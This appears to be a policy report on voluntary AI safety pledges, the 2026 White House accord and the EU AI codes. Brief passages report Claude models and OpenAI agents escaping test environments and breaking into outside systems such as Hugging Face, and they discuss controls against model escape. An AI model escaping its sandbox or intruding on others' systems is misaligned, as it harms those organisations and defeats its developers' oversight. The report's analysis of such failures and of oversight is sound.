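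Membership of the forum may have helped, since the forum published technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. But its members are also among the largest or best-funded developers, with more staff to test models and write about them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better, which would be selection rather than an effect of joining.

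The scores measure what companies disclosed. If two companies had guarded their weights equally well since 2021, but only one had described its precautions, in a 2024 blog post, that company would score one on the indicator for weight security and the other would score zero, even though neither had changed its security since signing.

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. This matters most for model weights, because companies have good reason not to reveal their security measures to potential thieves, and several signatories hardly develop models of their own. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that others could disclose more without much danger.

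To find out whether signing changed conduct, researchers would need at least scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for future pledges. Each company would report after, for example, six months on what it had done about each commitment and whether it had changed anything because of the pledge. These reports would give outsiders some evidence of how much the pledge changed what companies did.

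The journalist Melissa Heikkilä reached similar conclusions in a survey for *MIT Technology Review*, published a year after the first seven companies signed. She asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. She found the most progress in red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less evidence of progress in information sharing and public reporting. She too relied on what companies were willing to tell her.

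### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew companies from more countries. Besides most of the large American developers, the first 16 signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20.

The most precise promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a document had appeared by then, but the requirements for its contents were much less precise.

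Three of the signatories had already published frameworks before the Seoul announcement, so the commitment to publish required nothing new of them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its first version a few days before the announcement. Magic and Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind at the end of 2025.

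About 60% of the signatories kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check, some of them late. But the cluster of publications around the Paris summit is fairly good evidence that a pledge backed only by reputation can affect conduct. Six companies that had no framework published one close to the deadline they had agreed to nine months earlier. Some may have been preparing for European and American rules anyway, but those rules don't explain why so many chose the same month.

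Some companies that did publish also fell short. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models but not those already in use. It promised a final version within three months but took more than six, and released a major new model, Grok 4, in the meantime.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was keeping its promises. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

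The three cases differ in how clear the breach was. xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. The other two cases depended on whether an "experimental" release counts as a release, and which models count as "frontier". With no regulator or arbitrator to settle those questions, the companies answered them for themselves, and critics could only complain. None of the three companies faced a penalty under the pledge.

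### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also remained free to rewrite their frameworks, and several have made their promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, has a similar effect because its criterion is whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. The same model can therefore become acceptable once a competitor offers equally dangerous abilities.

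Anthropic moved furthest from its original promise. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A version from October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without similar protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do.

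These clauses would make sense in an assurance game. In the earlier example, a firm that complied alone lost 2, while two firms that both breached got 0. If a firm can relax its safeguards as soon as its rival does, the loss of 2 shrinks to about 0. With a probability *q* that its rival complies, the firm expects 3*q* from complying and 2*q* from breaching, so it risks almost nothing by promising safety, however little it trusts its rival. A matching clause might therefore lead a company to promise more than it otherwise would, much as an escape clause can.

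That calculation assumes there are only two firms and that each can see immediately what the other is doing. With ten developers, one careless firm may be enough to release the other nine from their pledges. If each of a company's nine rivals has a 95% chance of maintaining its safeguards, the chance that at least one won't is about 37%. No neutral party judges whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to think that they are not. Its rivals may then relax their own safeguards in response.

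It is debatable whether the revisions also break the Seoul pledge. The promise to stop if risks were too high made no exception for competitors' behaviour, but a company that sets its own risk thresholds can also change them. Some of the recent changes in wording result instead from new laws on developers' published policies.

A company that weakens a public promise still risks some damage to its reputation, and each of these revisions drew criticism. The developers evidently expected that criticism to harm them less than falling behind competitors would.

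### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight of AI than the government wanted to provide. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to regulate themselves and stop pretending that they needed permission, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

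The accord came from one of the companies, Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported the role of its head, Mark Zuckerberg. He had sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gathered support for it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September.

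Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, as did Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir as guests who did not sign. Apple was not at the lunch.

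The document's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, including the four layers of control that each company has to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and have to ensure that models do not break into other systems.
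2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies will take the steps whether or not a law requires it.

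The first layer addresses a real failure. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the wording leaves a lot to the companies, including the choice of auditor and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the method of testing. None of the four layers requires companies to publish what their auditors find. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, and a future study like Wang and colleagues' would again depend on what companies chose to disclose.

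### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. When asked about harmful uses of AI, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That threat applies to people who misuse models, but not obviously to a signatory that never hired an auditor.

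Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), a broadly favourable commentary from a free-market think tank, credits the accord with more force, partly because regulators might prosecute a company for false public promises. It also supports the freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing, but objects that the text leaves the government's role open. Nobody has said which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether a sanction would be a fine or something closer to a ban.

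The Cato Institute worries that this gives the executive wide latitude to punish companies, and cites export controls on Anthropic's models as a tool the government might use. The worry is reasonable, but such a sanction would not make the accord enforceable in the sense used here. Because the government can restrict exports for many reasons, it could punish a company that kept its promise and ignore a breach by a company it likes. Fear of the government may well have encouraged companies to sign, but it gives them less reason to comply than to sign, unless they expect the government to check.

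### Carrying out the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, in a limited step towards checking whether companies keep their pledges. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its other leaders, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its main job is to coordinate federal policy, and nothing in the announcement gave it power to penalise signatories.

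Task force members met all six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates described earlier for auditors, internal standards and board reviews. According to CNA, the companies also promised to announce, by 31 December, a process for introducing controls that stop models from unexpectedly entering other systems.

None of those deadlines had arrived by 5 December, so it is too early to judge compliance. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether a company has named its auditor and published its process, but it will be much harder for them to see whether the internal team has the authority to delay a profitable model. The Seoul experience suggests that the companies will mostly produce the items that are easy to check around the deadline, and that the quality will vary.

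### Who stays out of a non-binding pledge

Some companies decline to sign safety pledges even when the pledges carry no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon are clear examples. Both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and both had leaders at the lunch in 2026, but neither signed the accord there. Legal force can't explain the difference, because none of the three pledges had any. The companies may have had too little notice or been reluctant to endorse a text drafted by a competitor. AMD and Palantir didn't sign either, but they are weaker examples because the accord is aimed at companies that train or deploy frontier models, and neither is mainly known for that.

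In September 2023, Canada's government launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The code covers accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The first signatories included Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus, but not Google, Meta or OpenAI, even though all three had joined the White House commitments two months earlier. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to sign because he thought Canada needed more builders rather than more referees.

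The objection makes more sense if it is aimed at the law that might follow than at the code itself, which nobody can enforce. The government had presented the code as a bridge to a planned law on AI. As in the earlier example, endorsing a voluntary text can have a downside if it makes such a law more likely.

A company's choice to sign also depends on who is asking, as Chinese companies show. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance with close links to the state. These resemble the Seoul commitments on testing, security and transparency, but do not include the promise to stop if risks are too high. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed at Seoul. The domestic commitments were less demanding, and came from an organisation the companies had more reason to please. Companies in China also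 need official clearance to offer many AI services to the public, so refusing could have done them more harm than signing.

Non-binding pledges attract many signatories, but membership also depends on who is invited, the politics of the host country and what companies expect to happen later. The Bangladesh Accord attracted a large membership despite its penalties, and not everyone in AI has joined pledges that carry none.

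### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

One view is that a voluntary pledge gives legislators something to copy. Companies try out the measures, the public learns which ones work, and a law then extends them to everyone. The 2026 signatories mentioned this possibility in the accord, and Zuckerberg called it a start. The proposals already before Congress include audits, so the accord may provide experience that a future law can use. Senate Majority Leader John Thune also said that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

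A law could also bind companies that never signed a pledge. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new developer reached the frontier and refused to follow a standard it had not signed. Courts might treat the standard as normal good practice and hold everyone to it, but that would take years of lawsuits, and smaller companies would then have to follow rules that the largest ones wrote.

The opposing view is that the pledge relieves the pressure for a law. The timing supports this view. Executives had spent weeks asking for regulation, and the idea for the pledge came from a conversation with Speaker Johnson, who had been resisting calls for quick legislation. On the day of the signing, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Duball describes the pledge as a stopgap for federal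 legislation that Trump still opposes.

But Trump and Johnson opposed quick legislation before the accord existed, so the accord may have delayed it very little. How much the delay matters depends on how likely a law was and how much better it would have been. If a law would do 100 units of good and the accord lowers its chance of passing from 20% to 15%, the accord has to do at least 5 units of good to make up for the loss. If the chance was only 2% without the accord, the expected loss is at most 2 units, and even a modest improvement in companies' controls would justify the accord.

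Earlier pledges don't settle whether voluntary commitments undermine binding rules. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, but Trump rescinded it after returning to office, while the commitments formally remained. In Canada, the planned AI law lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, and the voluntary code stayed in place. Changes of government and parliamentary timing are enough to explain why the stronger measures ended, and there is no sign that either pledge was the cause.

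The Seoul commitments support the more hopeful view, because publishing a safety framework has since become a legal duty for some developers. For the 2026 accord, Trump's task force should provide an early clue. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

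## European codes tied to a law

A company that signed the White House accord but never hires an auditor breaks a promise, not a law. If a signatory of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI skips a promised safety test, it may also be breaking the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. But the Act binds every company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, so companies that refused to sign the code face the same fines and must have had another reason for refusing.

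### What a signature changes

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of task. The Act requires their providers to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms that the models could cause. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

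The Act states these duties broadly. The code, which came out on 10 July 2025, spells them out in three chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that signs the safety chapter undertakes to:

- write a safety framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards it will need at each level and its estimate of when its models will reach the next one;
- confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market;
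- assess the model's risks before release, and keep monitoring them afterwards;
- let qualified outsiders test the model, with some exceptions;
- send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and tell it about serious incidents.

As under the Seoul pledge, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but here it has to justify its criteria to an authority that can fine it.

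European Commission guidance explains what happens to companies that don't sign. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, also covers fines.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| Showing compliance | Follows the code's measures | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough |
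| Scrutiny | AI Office mainly checks whether it follows the code | May get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Unfinished measures in the first year | AI Office assumes good faith | No such assurance |
| Fines | Following the code may reduce them | No such reduction |

The Commission suggests that companies that don't sign the code compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, which makes the code the benchmark for them too.

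The code is only loosely enforceable. A signatory can withdraw at any time, although it then loses the advantages in the table and must still comply with the Act. The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission can penalise only a breach of the Act, but a company that ignored the code would find such a breach harder to deny.

Those advantages are worth more to large companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. If signing lowered the chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, it would be worth €30 million to a company with sales of €100 billion, which faces a maximum of €3 billion. It would be worth €150,000 to a company with sales of €200 million, which faces a maximum of €15 million.

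### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to fine anyone for breaking them. It can now demand information, test models, order corrections and impose fines. (Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

The AI Office had started to interpret the code more strictly shortly before that date, through a taskforce of signatories that it chairs. In July 2026 it addressed the clauses that let developers relax their safeguards if rivals do. It told signatories that they may use such *marginal-risk* arguments only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. An outside body now judges how developers use those clauses, at least for models on the EU market.

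The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of the new powers taking effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had skipped informal talks with the AI Office. A company risks a fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, even if it has broken no other rule.

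In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. It later asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

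Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fines under these rules by early December.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the code in full, so signing evidently doesn't prevent an investigation. This doesn't show that signing attracts investigations, because their incidents were also the most prominent. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

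The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the courts agree with those lawyers, signatories may have only their reputations as a reason to follow that part of the code.

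Detection is another weak point. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and how much computing power companies use. The safety chapter's drafters had already asked for a safety unit of 100 staff. If a breach would save a company 0.3% of its annual sales, even the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of being caught and fined is at least 10%.

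The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The campaigners Soares interviewed, however, wanted early action because they expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

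### Who signed and who refused

The Commission published the first signatures on 1 August 2025, a day before the Act's duties began. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among them. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. TechInformed noted that the list had no Chinese companies.

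By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI. Eight small organisations had dropped off and three others had joined. The large developers that had signed were still listed, and Meta and the major Chinese developers were still absent. The total matters less for the safety chapter, because most of the 21 companies don't make models advanced enough to have its extra duties. Seven large developers have accepted that chapter, and its drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind.

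Meta complains that the code goes beyond the Act. The Commission answers that the code only explains how to meet duties that exist anyway.

The code may add nothing to the Act in law, but signing it leaves a company less free to choose the least demanding interpretation of the Act. The Act requires providers of advanced models to evaluate them but doesn't expressly require outside evaluators, whereas the code normally does. A company that hasn't signed can argue that its own tests are enough, an argument it would largely give up by signing.

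Meta's stated reasons still don't explain why it differed from its competitors, because several of them signed despite similar complaints. Google warned that the code might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Microsoft said the Act needed simplifying. Meta also had about as much to gain as anyone from a lower risk of fines. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) puts Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $56.31 billion. At that rate, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $6.8 billion.

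Meta may have declined to sign because it had been releasing models for anyone to download, which makes it harder to monitor how people use them, although Mistral does the same and signed. Or Meta may have thought that a large fine was unlikely whether or not it signed, or expected the American government's support. That government had criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

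xAI's choice is easier to interpret. It objected most to the copyright chapter, which it called overreach, and said that the code's other parts would harm innovation. The three chapters rest on the same Act and carry the same maximum fine, so xAI must have chosen between them by content. It accepted the chapter on safety.

Meta could have done the same. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the Commission had confirmed before Meta's refusal that companies could opt out of individual chapters. Since Meta turned down all three chapters, its objection went beyond copyright.

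### What changed between the drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the work, which went through three drafts before the final text. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part and sent in over 1,600 written comments. The list of risks that a company must always assess changed considerably during this process.

| Version | Risks that every company must assess |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research |
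| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, plus any others that the company identifies in a required search |

The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, which Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticized. Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended to make it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

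The drafters had a legal argument for the shorter list. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, because the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. As a compromise, the final text left discrimination off the list of four compulsory risks but required companies to search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, a step that had been optional.

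Industry had pressed for a lighter text. In early 2025 Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, had concluded that technology companies had better access to the drafting and had weakened the rules. The discrimination clause was weakened after Meta's paper, which fits their account but doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause, because the drafters also had a legal argument for the change. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued that even the third draft contained entirely new measures with no basis in the Act.

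The rules on outside evaluation also became narrower. The March draft required outsiders to assess a model's systemic risks before release, which included testing it, but the final text requires only the testing. A company can skip this outside testing if the model is as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as an open call lasting 20 working days.

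It is hard to say who won this change, because when negotiators talk in private, the published drafts show what changed but not who asked for it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

The concessions may have helped persuade some companies to sign. Google signed despite its reservations, and its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. Meta still didn't sign, and the concessions made the code less demanding for every company that did. The chapter opt-out didn't have this effect, since the copyright chapter stayed intact for everyone else when xAI refused it.

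### The code that Meta signed

The EU's second AI code covers the marking of AI-generated content. Like the first, it supports duties in the AI Act, and those duties carry the same maximum fine. On 28 July 2026, five days before they took effect, Meta announced that it was signing the code.

Under the code, AI-generated images, sound and video must carry two marks that software can read: signed data about the file's origin and an invisible watermark. Text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) also needs a watermark. Companies must offer a free tool for detecting their own AI's output and delete whatever people submit to it straight after the check. By February 2027, signatories must also make their detection methods work together. Under a separate section, businesses that publish AI-generated content are asked to label deepfakes and some kinds of text.

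These rules became stricter in at least one respect during drafting. Earlier versions let companies use a certificate of origin instead of watermarking text, but the final version does not, according to PPC Land. Meta signed this code but refused another whose requirements for outside evaluation had been loosened.

The marking code probably required less change from Meta. Reinisch traces the company's labelling of AI content back to February 2024. The code also does not cover what Meta trains its models on or how it tests them for catastrophic risks. But Meta's detection tool was still a research demonstration, so the promise of a free public tool required more than the company was already doing.

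The benefit of signing may have been greater too. A company that refuses the general-purpose code has to satisfy one authority, the AI Office. According to the European Commission, a company that refuses the marking code has to show the authorities of different member states that its methods are adequate, and each authority makes its own assessment. A service that operates throughout the EU might have to persuade 27 of them.

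The contents of the two codes and the value of signing them explain Meta's choices better than the timing of enforcement does, though timing may also have mattered. In July 2025, fines under the rules for general-purpose models were still a year away, whereas the marking duties were about to become enforceable when Meta signed the marking code. If that urgency persuaded Meta, the approaching penalties encouraged it to join rather than deterring it. But the Commission's power to fine model developers began in August 2026, on the same day the marking duties became enforceable, and Meta had still not signed the general-purpose code the following month.

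The marking code kept gaining signatories after the duties applied. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for companies that make AI systems or marking tools, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many signatories are small firms that may only recently have heard of the code, so the growth is weak evidence of how penalties affect large developers.

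Amazon and xAI are not on the list. xAI makes Grok, the tool behind a formal investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 into manipulated sexual images on the social network X, according to Help Net Security. xAI may have stayed out because signing would have brought technical work and closer attention to the conduct under investigation. Under adverse selection, a company in that position would instead have signed to improve its image.

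### A disinformation code that gained auditors

Both AI codes had a law behind them from the beginning, but the EU's code on disinformation existed for years before it had one, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version in 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised, among other things, to cut the advertising income of sites that spread falsehoods and to act against fake accounts, but nobody could penalise them if they failed.

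A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies chose which measures to accept. They knew that the code was meant to gain legal weight under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which was close to adoption.

Twitter, then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023, three months before the Act's duties began for the largest platforms. The other big platforms stayed. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code under the Act, effective 1 July. The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, which now also covers whether they keep their promises under the code.

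Before the change took effect, the platforms revised their lists of accepted measures. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found that by January 2025 the large platforms had dropped about 31% of the measures on their 2022 lists. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status.

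Only one major platform left, but those that stayed promised much less, so a count of signatories would not have shown most of the effect. This fits the earlier idea that a company facing a penalty may prefer to weaken its promise and remain a member.

Other factors may also have played a part. Musk had cut Twitter's moderation staff heavily before it left the code. The political climate in the United States had turned against fact-checking, and Meta ended its American programme in January 2025. Google had decided to stop selling political advertising in the EU because of a separate law, which made promises about such advertising less relevant. But these factors don't explain why Google tied its withdrawal to the change in the code's status, and that timing is better evidence of deterrence than the 31% figure.

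A platform that makes fewer promises can still improve its conduct if audits make it keep enough of them. Suppose it had promised 100 measures and carried out 60. If it then dropped 31, it would have to carry out at least 61 of the remaining 69, or about 88%, to do more than before. Some of the dropped promises may never have been kept, since Google had never added fact-checks in the way the code envisaged.

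Signatories to the code also get less in return than signatories to the AI codes do. Under the preamble to the Digital Services Act, taking part does not by itself create a presumption of compliance, but the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether a platform has broken the law. Twitter, now X, remained subject to the Act after leaving the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, all of which breached duties in the Act itself.

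### The same developers under four texts

The table compares eleven developers under the Seoul pledge and the White House accord, which have no penalties, and under the two AI codes, which are tied to a law.

| Developer | Seoul pledge, 2024 | General-purpose AI code, 2025 | Marking code, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
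| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes, later | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Ten of the eleven companies signed at Seoul, and six signed the general-purpose code in full. The lower number does not by itself show that penalties deterred companies, because the White House accord, which like the Seoul commitments has no penalties, also has six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon accepted the general-purpose code and then declined the accord.

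The Seoul pledge was also much easier to accept. It runs to a few pages and contains no copyright rules, and its signatories wrote most of the detail. The Chinese companies may have stayed out of the EU codes because they expect to do little business in Europe. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, so the codes concern a smaller part of its work. Mistral had no obvious reason to join an American president's initiative.

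Comparing the two EU codes avoids some of these problems, since both fall under the same Act and have the same maximum fine. Meta signed only the second and Amazon only the first. The threat of a fine can't explain why two such large companies made opposite choices, so the contents of the codes, or the companies' circumstances at the time, must have mattered more.

The different consequences of withdrawing may explain why the disinformation code lost so many promises while no large signatory had left the general-purpose code by September 2026. A platform that dropped a fact-checking measure was no longer audited on it and had only the broader duties of the Digital Services Act to meet. An AI developer that withdrew from the general-purpose code in August 2026 would have faced the same fines as before, with more paperwork and probably more questions from the AI Office.

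## American laws that hold AI developers to their own promises

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the biggest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can refuse to sign a European code, but this requirement is mandatory, although each company still decides what its framework promises. Older consumer-protection laws apply more broadly, covering any company that misleads the public, even about a promise it made voluntarily.

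### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* attributes the veto to concerns that the earlier bill's broad scope and strict enforcement could stifle innovation. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that the new law would be the broadest of its kind in the United States.

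The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later training. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year need a framework. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic information about each new one, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

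The framework has to address *catastrophic risk*, which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

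A large developer must:

- publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of models it uses only internally;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use;
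- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A company breaks the law if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about these risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so rivals and campaign groups can only complain. A company can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such defence for failing to follow its framework.

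SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General. This protection may matter more than the fine, because outsiders seldom know whether a company ran a test it promised to run.

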